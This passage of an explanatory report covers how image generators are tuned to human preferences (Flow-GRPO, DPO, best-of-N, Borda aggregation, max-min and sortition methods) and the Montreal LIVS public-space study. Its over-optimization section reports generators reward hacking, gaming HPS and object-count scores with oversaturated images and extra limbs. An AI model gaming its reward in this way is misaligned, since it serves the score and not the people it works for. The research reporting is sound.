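### Reinforcement learning over denoising steps

The solution gives the target probabilities but no practical way to reach them. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. Calculating the probability of a finished picture is impractical, but *VGGRPO* (2026) explains that the probability of each step is easy to calculate.

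*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this fact to treat each step as a decision. The generator makes a picture, the reward model scores it, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. The method works with any score, including a count of objects or a yes-or-no check. According to *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025), its objective contained no penalty for moving away from the base model. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method and a similar one from 2023 became unstable when trained on more than about 100 prompts.

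Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX created another difficulty. They use flow matching, in which the model learns a direct path from noise to picture, and the same starting noise always leads to the same result. Reinforcement learning needs some randomness so that the generator can try alternatives. For *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a little noise at each step and adjusted the path so that the overall mix of pictures stayed the same. Training then repeats four steps:

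1. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt.
2. The reward model scores them. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
3. Training makes the steps behind above-average pictures more likely and those behind below-average pictures less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.
4. The penalty pulls the generator back toward the base model.

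Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps per picture during training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. They tuned a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on separate tasks. Its accuracy rose from 63 to 95 percent on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, and from 59 to 92 percent at writing text in pictures.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a slim majority influence the generator as much as a larger one. In a group with equal numbers of painted and photographic wedding pictures that differ only in style, every painting scores +1 and every photograph −1 after the second step, whether 60 percent of raters preferred paintings or only 51 percent. The effect is weaker with real pictures, which also differ in other ways, but it still makes the table above only a rough guide to these methods.

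When Liu and colleagues tuned for GenEval without the penalty, accuracy still reached 95 percent, but a separate image quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01. They also tuned for PickScore, a reward model trained on the Pick-a-Pic users' choices. Without the penalty, image quality held up, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this and lowered PickScore only slightly, from 23.41 to 23.31, though training took longer.

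Xue and colleagues, who developed a similar method at the same time, leave the penalty out by default because they saw little difference in performance. Liu and colleagues' scores for the preference task were also nearly the same with and without it. Neither team's main results include a measure of variety, so a developer who relied on them could easily miss the loss of a minority style.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power because the generator has to keep making new pictures. Xue and colleagues used 8 high-end processors for Stable Diffusion, 32 for FLUX and 64 for a video model. Much later work tries to reduce this computation. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. One method it describes, DenseGRPO, predicts the finished picture at each step and scores the prediction to identify which steps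 helped. Another, BranchGRPO, has several pictures share their early steps, and it cut training time by 55 percent compared with DanceGRPO. *OP-GRPO* (2026) corrects for the mismatch that arises when training uses pictures from an earlier version of the generator.

Researchers still haven't settled whether to include the penalty. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) includes it in the standard objective, while the generic training procedure in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves it out.

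### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO avoids both the separate reward model and the constant generation of new pictures. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and turned it around. If the tuned probabilities depend on the rewards, one can also work out the rewards from the probabilities:

r = β × log(tuned probability / base probability) + a constant for the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the constant cancels out. The developer can then train the generator directly on the preference pairs with this loss:

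loss = −log σ(β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l)))

Here w is the picture the rater chose, l is the one the rater rejected, p is the probability under the generator in training, and p₀ is the probability under the base model. The function σ turns a gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training makes the chosen picture more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger changes for pairs the generator currently ranks in the wrong order.

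DPO aims at the same solution as the penalized objective, so it also reduces the share of outputs that reflect minority tastes. If 60 percent of votes favour paintings and β is 0.1, the loss is smallest when the generator produces paintings about 98 percent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the reward in DPO is undefined for outputs that the base model never produces and unreliable for those it rarely produces. DPO may therefore work poorly for a wedding tradition that was scarce in the training data, even if many raters prefer it.

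The DPO loss requires the probability of a whole picture, which is impractical to calculate for an image generator. In 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. Instead of calculating that probability, they add noise to both pictures in a pair and measure how well the generator removes it. Training then rewards the generator for improving on the base model more for the chosen picture than for the rejected one. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) revises the method and reports higher scores from PickScore and two other reward models.

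DPO's simplicity suits projects with limited money and data. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used it to tune Stable Diffusion XL on 35,510 judgments about public spaces in Montreal. But its effect may be weaker than that of other methods. Xue and colleagues tuned an older Stable Diffusion model with several methods and scored the results with HPS, the reward model they had trained on. DPO raised the score only from 0.239 to 0.241, while the 2023 reinforcement learning method raised it to 0.297 and their own method raised it to 0.365. A method called ReFL, which passes corrections from the reward model back into the generator, reached 0.357, but it needs a reward model that allows this and, for video, a lot of memory. These figures come from the developers of the highest-scoring method, and they measure how well each method raises a score rather than how much people like the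 pictures.

### Using a score without tuning

A reward model can affect what users see even if the developer does no preference tuning. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several such uses of reward models.

A developer can use the scores to filter training data, keeping only pictures above some threshold. This takes little compute, since the reward model scores each picture once. But the generator never learns from the rejected pictures, so the raters' taste becomes part of the base model. A penalty for moving away from that base model then keeps the generator close to a range of pictures that the raters' taste has already narrowed.

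In best-of-N selection, the generator makes N pictures for a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. This requires N times as much generation for each picture the user receives, plus the scoring. It can also make a style that a minority prefers rare. If half of the base model's pictures are paintings and half are photographs, and the reward model always scores paintings slightly higher, the user receives a photograph only when all N pictures are photographs. That happens about 6 percent of the time with four pictures and 1.6 percent with six, so choosing the best of six has about the same effect as tuning with β = 0.1. In practice the effect would be weaker, because a good photograph can outscore a poor painting.

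The third option is to optimize the starting noise. The generator's weights stay fixed while a program searches for the noise ε that leads to the highest-scoring picture for the prompt p:

maximise R(G(ε, p), p)

Here G is the generator and R is the reward model. The program makes a picture, scores it, calculates how small changes to the noise would affect the score, adjusts the noise and tries again. An extra term restrains the search. Abdel Magid and colleagues used this method with generators that need only one denoising step, which keeps each round short. Even so, every picture takes several rounds, and the method only works with a reward model for which the program can calculate how the score would change. The search can also change things the user never mentioned, including the apparent race or gender of the people in the picture.

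Best-of-N selection and noise optimization are easy to undo. The developer can switch them off for one user or use a different reward model for another, whereas tuning changes the generator for everyone who uses that version.

### Over-optimization

A reward model only approximates what raters like. If the generator is optimized hard enough against it, it starts producing pictures that score well because of features the raters don't value. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. It is a separate problem from the underrepresentation of minority tastes, which happens even with a perfect reward model.

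In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned the image model Janus-Pro with different rewards and tracked several other scores during training. When they used HPS as the reward, the colours became vivid and then oversaturated, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. The other scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. When they rewarded the model for including the objects in the prompt, it drew simpler scenes and scored lower on beauty. Every version also produced physical errors, such as duplicate limbs or a human body with a bear's head.

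The reward models often failed to detect such errors. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which one had visible flaws and the other did not. HPS scored the better picture higher in 53 percent of pairs, which is close to chance. A widely used aesthetic score did so in only 42 percent, and ImageReward, the best of the existing models, did so in 68 percent.

Xue and colleagues saw similar signs when they tuned generators on HPS alone. The pictures looked unnatural and "oily", and while FLUX's HPS score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, its GenEval accuracy fell from 66 to 56 percent. Adding a second reward for matching the prompt raised GenEval accuracy to 69 percent and made the pictures look more natural, though HPS rose less. Hong and colleagues also found that combining rewards helped, but only partly.

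He, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to protect variety directly in *GARDO* by giving extra reward to pictures that are both good and different from the rest. They report more diverse results without slower learning. Still, *PAST* (August 2026) describes reward hacking in these generators as unresolved.

Lost variety, unlike oily skin or extra limbs, shows only when someone compares many pictures for the same prompt. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) does this by plotting reward against a measure of how different the pictures look. This helps detect when a generator has settled on one style, but it might not reveal a cultural loss, because pictures of weddings can vary in colour, pose and setting and still all come from one tradition.

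## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

A reward model gives each picture a single score for everybody, so when raters disagree, the score has to favour some of them over others. Even if the developer never decided whom to favour, fitting the scores determines this by a rule long used in elections.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule it is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. The rater's identity is usually hidden, because developers pool the votes anonymously. The instructions can be hidden too, if some raters were asked to pick helpful answers and others harmless ones.

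They proved that a reward model fitted to pooled votes ranks outputs by their Borda count:

Borda count of A = the average, over the other outputs X, of the probability that a random rater prefers A to X

(Their version also compares A with itself, which doesn't change the order.) This rule is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election that uses it, a candidate earns more points the higher each voter ranks it, and the candidate with the most points wins.

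This is because training adjusts each picture's score until the Bradley-Terry formula predicts as many wins for that picture as it has in the data. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking pictures by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. The proof assumes unlimited votes, with every pair compared equally often, and a model flexible enough to give any picture any score. Real datasets meet these conditions only roughly.

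DPO still combines people's judgments by a vote, even though it has no reward model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat DPO and training with a reward model as equivalent, and find that both follow the Borda rule when no constraint keeps the generator near its base model. They describe the result as serving a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everybody's votes at once and who may resemble none of the voters.

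Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Poorer students need this information badly, but every vote counts the same regardless of how much the topic matters to the voter, so after training the chatbot mentions the grants less.

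### Three styles of mural

Suppose a city wants to use a generator to design a mural. Style A is abstract, style B is a realistic scene from local history, and style C puts recognisable figures among abstract shapes. Group M makes up 60 percent of residents and group N the other 40 percent. Members of the same group agree on how much they value each style, on a scale from 0 to 10, and everyone always votes for the style they value more.

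| Style | Value to M (60%) | Value to N (40%) | Mean value | Worst-off group's value | Average share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7.6 | 7 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 40% |

A beats C by 60 votes to 40 because all of M prefers it. A also beats B by 60 to 40, as does C. A therefore has the highest Borda count, and a reward model fitted to these votes scores A about 0.27 points above C and C about 0.27 points above B. If the base model produces the three styles equally often and the developer tunes it with β = 0.1, the tuned generator produces style A about 93 percent of the time and C about 6 percent.

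Anyone who could see the values would probably choose C. It has the highest mean, and it is the only style that neither group values at zero. M would give up two points and N would gain seven.

The Borda rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in N claimed to prefer C to B, C would win all its votes against B and 40 percent of its votes against A. Its average of 70 percent would be higher than A's, so N would get a mural it values at 7 instead of 0. M could respond by claiming to prefer B to C, which would make A the winner again. Raters paid by the task may have little reason to do this, but an organised group voting on a public platform might.

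### What the votes leave out

A better way of counting these votes would not reliably find the compromise, because the same votes can come from values that make a different output best. If N valued C at 1 instead of 7, N would still rank B first, C second and A last, so every vote would stay the same. But the mean value of C would fall to 5.2, and A would be the best choice by that standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no method can always recover the order of mean values from comparisons alone. The order given by the votes does match the order of mean values when people differ only by random variation of the same kind for every output, but M and N don't differ in that way.

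The situation improves if people waver between options they like almost equally, because votes carry information about strength of feeling only when people are somewhat inconsistent. For example, members of M might pick A over C only 73 percent of the time because they value the two almost equally, while members of N, who care much more, pick C over A 97 percent of the time. If everyone's consistency depends in this way on how much more they value one option than the other, C beats A with 55 percent of the votes and has the highest Borda count. If people become more decisive, so that M picks A over C 88 percent of the time, A wins again.

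Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the highest mean value that any mix of outputs could achieve, divided by the mean value the trained model achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method loses no value. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 for raters as consistent as those in the 73 percent case, or below about 5 in the 88 percent case. These figures are for the worst case over all possible populations. For very consistent raters, the worst case for ordinary reward-based tuning is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. If the generator must also stay near its base model, that worst case can grow exponentially with the raters' consistency.

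An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in a vote. It achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, but that doesn't ensure a better result in every case. For the mural, it would also choose A if people always voted for the style they value more, because A would beat each of the other two styles.

### Training for the worst-off group

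Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximizing the value for the worst-off group. The developer has to choose the number of groups but doesn't have to know who belongs to each. The procedure starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's votes. It then retrains each model on its raters' votes, reassigns the raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. In each round of tuning, the program finds the group whose reward model gives the generator the lowest average score and updates the generator to raise that score, with the usual penalty for moving away from the base model.

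For the mural, this leads mostly to style C. Since a generator can mix styles, the exact answer is ten pictures in style C for every one in style B, which gives both groups an average value of about 7.3.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's votes. With equal numbers of raters from two groups, it predicted the first group's votes correctly 67 percent of the time and the second group's 70 percent. When they made the second group smaller, so that the first outnumbered it ten to one, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than chance.

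They also tuned a language model, Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untuned model according to each group's tastes. In one of three pairs of groups, the max-min version won 57.5 percent of comparisons for one group and 60 percent for the other. The version with a single reward model and a ten-to-one ratio between the groups won 55 and 45 percent. But the max-min version seems to have learned from equal numbers in each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an even split. That model won 56 and 52 percent, so the max-min version still did better, but by a smaller margin. GPT-4 also simulated the raters as two distinct types, and real people may not fall into such clear groups.

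The earlier test with a small model, GPT-2, was also easier than the mural case. Four fifths of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and one fifth wanted short ones. The max-min model wrote reviews that were both positive and short, which was possible because neither group objected to what the other wanted.

Max-min training ignores how many people are in each group. If N were 1 percent of residents instead of 40, it would still favour C, although the mean value would then be 9.9 for A and 7.99 for C. A developer can also choose a rule between max-min and the ordinary mean. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of formulas with one adjustable number, α. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as α grows it gives more weight to whoever is worst off, until only they count. Choosing α is a moral decision that collecting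 more votes cannot settle.

### Making the raters match a population

Another approach keeps the voting rule but makes the voters more representative. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed sortition, the method used to select citizens' assemblies. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, here with quotas so that the panel resembles the population.

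They started with 1,394 raters from the PRISM dataset and set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. Many different panels would have qualified, and the lottery among them made the smallest chance that any rater had of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Sana and colleagues tuned Llama models with DPO on four versions of the data:

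- all 1,394 raters without weights, who supplied 57,750 preference pairs
- all of these raters, each weighted by their chance of selection (the soft panel)
- only the 145 raters on one panel drawn by lottery, with 5,737 pairs (the hard panel)
- the 230 raters whom PRISM itself labels as representative of the United States, with 9,541 pairs

They tested the models on the 75-clause constitution that American adults had written for Anthropic's experiment. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times by how well they followed the clause.

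| Training data (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | Average Borda score, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Hard panel | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative sample | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1.93 |
| No tuning | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the model trained on all raters 62 percent of the time, while the soft panel's model beat it only 52 percent. The models ranked in the same order at two smaller sizes.

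Representativeness probably doesn't explain most of the hard panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, training on a hard panel has the same objective as weighting everyone. If matching the population were what mattered, the soft panel should have done about as well. The hard panel's model was trained on each of its pairs about 20 times instead of twice, which may have helped. When the researchers cut its training short so that its total change matched the others', it still came first, by a slightly smaller margin. They also drew only one panel, so luck may have played a part. The 52 percent result is a cleaner test, but the soft version also stops prolific raters from counting for more than others with the same weight, so that result doesn't isolate representativeness either.

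The panel was selected with quotas to match the American population, but the quotas did not cover place of residence, so only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. Sana and colleagues also call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

Reweighting would not produce the compromise mural either, because the majority's preferred style would still win. If the raters already match the city's 60-40 split, reweighting changes nothing. If N were really 55 percent of residents and the original pool had too few of them, correct weights would make style B the winner, and M would get a mural it values at zero.

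### Separate models for separate groups

A developer can also give each group its own style. If M's members receive style A and N's receive style B, everyone gets a 10. This works for pictures that people use privately, but not for a mural, a museum poster or a film that a whole country watches, because everyone sees the same version.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on different groups' judgments behave differently. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot answers to prompts about gender and rated them on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypes and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. Women rated the answers as more toxic than men did. Conservatives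 gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants gave higher ratings for it than White participants did.

The researchers then used DPO to tune separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated this with seven language models. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

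These differences are consistent but small, and easy to misread. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. The researchers didn't ask Black participants whether they found the model trained on their own ratings less emotionally aware. They might well have disagreed with GPT-4o-mini, since they had rated the original answers more favourably than White participants had.

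Separate models become impractical when people belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, most with very few raters. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that needs only one model. During training, the method keeps a mix of outputs for each group, combines the mixes for the rater's groups, and updates them from that rater's single comparison. It matches the best possible worst-case guarantee for every group at once, but needs more data overall when groups are small.

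They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, meaning the best single mix of coffees would have given that group 8 percent more value than the new method did. Under Nash learning, the distortion averaged 1.28, or 28 percent more. But the groups have to be chosen in advance, and if membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a model that treats everyone alike.

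A group with few raters also needs training signal from outside the group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models for individual countries that also learn from the scores of general-purpose reward models, to keep their judgments balanced. This may make the country models more stable, but it could also bring back some of the general preferences they were meant to replace.

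### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Someone first has to decide what to do when people rate the same output differently. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that DPO needs one preferred picture per pair, so the researchers in the Montreal project had to reduce judgments on several criteria to a single label.

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of this decision. When their raters judged the same answer on the same quality, they disagreed about 85 percent of the time. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and tuned models on each version.

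| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Some of this is a matter of quantity, since keeping every rating preserves 5,475 judgments, while requiring full agreement leaves only around 260 answers to learn from. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative, because averaging reduced toxicity much more even though both leave at most one label per answer. An average can record that one of three raters was offended, which a majority vote discards. For a similar reason, five-point ratings reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings did (0.242 versus 0.198).

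However, lower toxicity does not make a model more pluralistic. Each of the five versions produced a single model that treats every user the same. The experiment shows that disagreement contains useful information about harm, but it does not show that the resulting models better represent the people who disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues represent disagreement in the reward model. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one number. Ideally, style A would receive a wide range, because some people love it and others get nothing from it. Style C would receive a narrow one. The developer could then tune for the low end of the range, which would favour C. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this approach on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred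 the harmful answer for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using the low end of the range reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The ranges are estimated from comparisons, so they cannot fully recover how strongly people feel.

### Three kinds of pluralism

These methods serve different goals, and a developer who wants a "pluralistic" generator has to specify which one. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model shows the whole range of reasonable answers (the name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable). A steerable model faithfully reflects a chosen view or group when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. Sorensen and colleagues wrote mainly about language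 models but expect the definitions to extend to images.

An Overton-pluralistic image generator asked for "a wedding" might return four pictures from four traditions, but someone still has to decide which few traditions to include. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a model should not get credit for variety alone. They would check what share of the views people hold appear in the output, and what share of the views in the output people actually hold. A picture of an invented ceremony would fail the second check.

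With a steerable generator, the user could ask for a picture of a Javanese Muslim wedding and get one that Javanese Muslims would recognise. A change in the picture does not prove that the steering worked, because a model can respond to a culture's name by exaggerating its stereotypes. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing the result with independent evidence from the group, and checking that the output stays the same on questions where groups hardly differ.

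A distributionally pluralistic generator would draw different weddings in proportion to how often they occur, or how often people want them, in some population. The results depend heavily on whether that population is one country or the world. For the mural, a generator that matched people's first choices would use style A 60 percent of the time and style B 40 percent. The mean value would be 5.2, lower than if it always used A, and it would never produce the compromise that both groups like. This kind of pluralism is more suitable for a researcher who wants to simulate public opinion than for a city that needs a design.

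The same distinctions apply to stories. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic story might include characters with each of the main views. A steerable model could, if the user asked, tell the story from the perspective of someone who has difficulty walking. A distributionally pluralistic model might write a hundred stories in which each opinion is as common among the characters as it is among residents.

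A model can match a population overall and still misrepresent every group in it. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and 80 percent of one group wants religious weddings but only 20 percent of the other does. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still produces religious weddings half the time, which matches the country's overall preference. Wu and Bodhwani use numbers like these to argue that developers should check each group separately. Of the 29 studies in their survey that named both a goal and a human population to measure it against, only four aimed to show a range of views, and none of those four did so for a particular country or subgroup.

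Ordinary tuning seems to make at least two of these goals harder to reach. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' survey answers with those of people in the United States and Japan. One Llama 2 model's distance from the American answers rose from 0.37 before tuning to 0.53 after, where 0 is a perfect match. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that models tuned to follow instructions are also poor at adapting to examples of a particular view or task. A different kind of training mostly restored this ability to the base model's level.

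### Groups are not views

People from the same demographic group often want different things, as Rastogi and colleagues found among raters of harmful images, but most of these methods treat them as if they wanted the same thing. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is full agreement. A model trained on women's ratings therefore reflects an average that many women would disagree with.

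*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes each rater's values in a short text, which a language model writes from examples of that person's judgments. These profiles held more information about how raters would judge things than their demographics did. Grouping raters by profile also explained their judgments better than grouping them by the most predictive demographic trait.

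Demographic groups are still useful because a developer can check whether a rater pool includes enough older people or enough Muslims, but cannot easily check whether it includes enough people who dislike glossy pictures. Groups that a computer finds from patterns in votes can also be hard to interpret, and nobody can speak for them. The choice of groups also affects the result. If a developer gives every group equal weight, splitting one group in two doubles its influence, even if its members' opinions stay the same.

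### Comparing how much people care

The argument for style C depends on numbers that votes do not provide. A developer could ask for ratings from 0 to 10 instead, but people use such scales differently. Suppose N's members are reserved and would never rate a mural above 3, so they rate A at 0, C at 2.1 and B at 3. The mean for C falls to about 5.6, and A wins with 6. Rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 10 would make C win again, but it would assume that everyone cares equally about murals, which is probably false. People also have a reason to exaggerate, since someone who gives only zeros and tens has more influence on the mean.

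Borda counts limit this problem by giving less weight to extreme feelings. That hurt the students who needed the grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Max-min training has the same difficulty, because the developer has to compare the groups' scores to decide who is worst off.

Some philosophers think that different values cannot be traded off on a common scale. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many who believe in a plurality of values hold this view, and that most machine learning is incompatible with it. The mural example assumes that a mixture of two styles can be worth 7 or 8 to people who would rather have one of them. That is plausible for abstract and realistic painting, but a person who believes that a sacred figure should never be depicted would not regard a tasteful depiction as most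 of what they wanted.

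## Steering toward one community's values: the cases tried so far

Researchers in Montreal spent two years asking residents what makes a good public space, then tuned an image generator on the residents' judgments. The project, LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), is probably the most thorough attempt so far to steer a generator toward one community's values. The gains were modest, and larger for some values than for others.

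### How residents of Montreal chose the criteria

Mushkani and colleagues contacted 100 community organizations, including neighbourhood councils, disability groups, faith groups and youth networks, and 30 took part. In six workshops, a total of 28 people looked at pairs of images of existing places and described their reactions. These sessions produced 634 concepts, such as good lighting, seating and signs in several languages. The researchers and participants merged similar ideas until 35 remained. Participants then ranked and refined these in another workshop and 34 interviews, and ended up with six criteria:

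- accessibility: people of all abilities can use the space, with ramps, lifts and clear signs
- safety: freedom from crime, hazards and harassment
- comfort: seating, shade, cleanliness and shelter from noise and weather
- invitingness: greenery, open layouts and other things that make people want to stay
- inclusivity: no exclusionary design, support for cultural and religious needs, signs in several languages
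- diversity: a range of uses and of demographic groups

Residents also wrote 440 image prompts, working in small groups with a computer scientist and an urban architect, and GPT-4o produced about 2,910 more. Stable Diffusion XL generated up to 20 pictures for each prompt, and a program kept the four that looked least alike. This made raters less likely to face a choice between near-identical pictures, although every picture still came from the same generator.

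Eighteen people rated each pair of pictures on three of the six criteria, chosen at random, because people in a pilot had found it hard to judge all six at once. For each criterion, raters moved a slider toward the better picture, or left it in the middle if neither was better. After cleaning, 35,510 comparisons remained for training. The evaluation of the tuned model added 2,200, for a published total of 37,710.

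### What the majority vote discarded

In Montreal, Mushkani and colleagues chose the winner of each pair by a majority vote across the criteria, which settled conflicts within a single person's judgment.

Suppose a rater slightly prefers the left picture for comfort and invitingness but strongly prefers the right one for accessibility, because the left picture has steps at the entrance. The left picture wins by two votes to one, and training makes the model more likely to produce pictures like it, including the steps. The label doesn't record that the left picture lost on accessibility. It also omits how strong each preference was, because the researchers converted the slider positions into wins and losses. Comfort and invitingness may also tend to go together, since a leafy square with benches does well on both, and they would then often outvote accessibility.

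The researchers did not use neutral answers in training, so a criterion had little influence on the labels if raters often left its slider in the middle. Raters gave the fewest judgments on inclusivity and many more on comfort and invitingness. The six criteria therefore had unequal weight in what the generator learned, even though each was equally likely to appear on the screen.

### What changed in the pictures

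The tuning took only 1,500 training steps on one graphics processor. Participants then compared new pictures from the tuned and original models. They chose the tuned model in 700 comparisons (32 percent) and the original in 300 (14 percent), and had no preference in about 1,100 (half). These rounded counts add up to 2,100 rather than 2,200, and a later thesis from the project gives 2,100 as the total.

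When raters had a preference, they chose the tuned model seven times out of ten. But the raters had taken part in the project, so this does not show that other people in Montreal would agree. Raters had a preference more often when residents had written the prompt than when GPT-4o had, possibly because the residents' prompts were more specific.

The tuned model drew clearer walkways and better seating, but it did not reliably draw ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. The researchers also tuned a version on accessibility alone. When they prompted it for a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms, it added more stairs. One picture is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a model might learn the general look of the places raters preferred without learning what makes a building accessible.

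Inclusivity and diversity had the most neutral answers in the evaluation, and criteria with more training judgments generally improved more. Mushkani and colleagues therefore suggest that more data may help. But this would help little if the pictures lack the relevant information.

Participants said in interviews that subtle or symbolic elements were not always visible. Whether a newcomer feels welcome in a square also depends partly on how people there behave.

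The rating instructions created another obstacle. Raters had to judge the space itself and ignore any people or animals in it. This makes sense for street design, since a picture should not win because the people in it look friendlier. But the project's definition of diversity includes the presence of different demographic groups, which raters could not properly judge while ignoring the people. Collecting more judgments under the same instructions would not solve this.

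Most participants favoured the tuned model at least slightly, but two people who joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that people less involved in those discussions may see the results differently. If so, the tuned model partly reflects a view that participants formed together, which other residents may not share. But two people could easily differ by chance, and they may have contributed fewer of the training judgments.

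Disability did not reliably predict people's choices either. Some raters with mobility difficulties were more likely to favour the tuned model, but one participant with a disability favoured it less than most. People with mobility difficulties typically gave the original model's pictures lower scores for accessibility or safety.

### What the follow-up adds

Rashid Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, published in July 2026, argues that the neutral answers are a "governance signal". On this view, a city should take them as a reason to discuss the question further instead of trying to train them away.

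The thesis also reports two smaller studies of existing Montreal streets. In one, 12 people judged 20 streets from 60 viewpoints. In the other, 28 residents gave interviews, rated and ranked street images, and discussed them in small groups. People agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but disagreement remained. People disagreed about inclusivity even when they looked at images of real streets, so the weak result for inclusivity in LIVS is less likely to be due only to the generator.

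Even so, a neutral answer is hard to interpret. Raters were told to use the middle of the slider if both pictures suited the criterion equally well or if neither did. Some may also have chosen it because they were torn or saw no difference. Only seeing no difference clearly means that tuning had no effect, so a city would have to ask raters what they meant before acting on their neutral answers.

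### How often generators miss what local people expect

*CulturalFrames* looks at a similar problem in ten countries, without tuning a generator. Nayak and colleagues began with Cultural Atlas, an educational resource based on interviews with communities. They used GPT-4o to turn the resource's descriptions of greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates into prompts, such as one for an Iranian family praying together at home. Two AI models screened the prompts, and then three people who knew the culture checked each one. Four generators produced images for the remaining 983 prompts.

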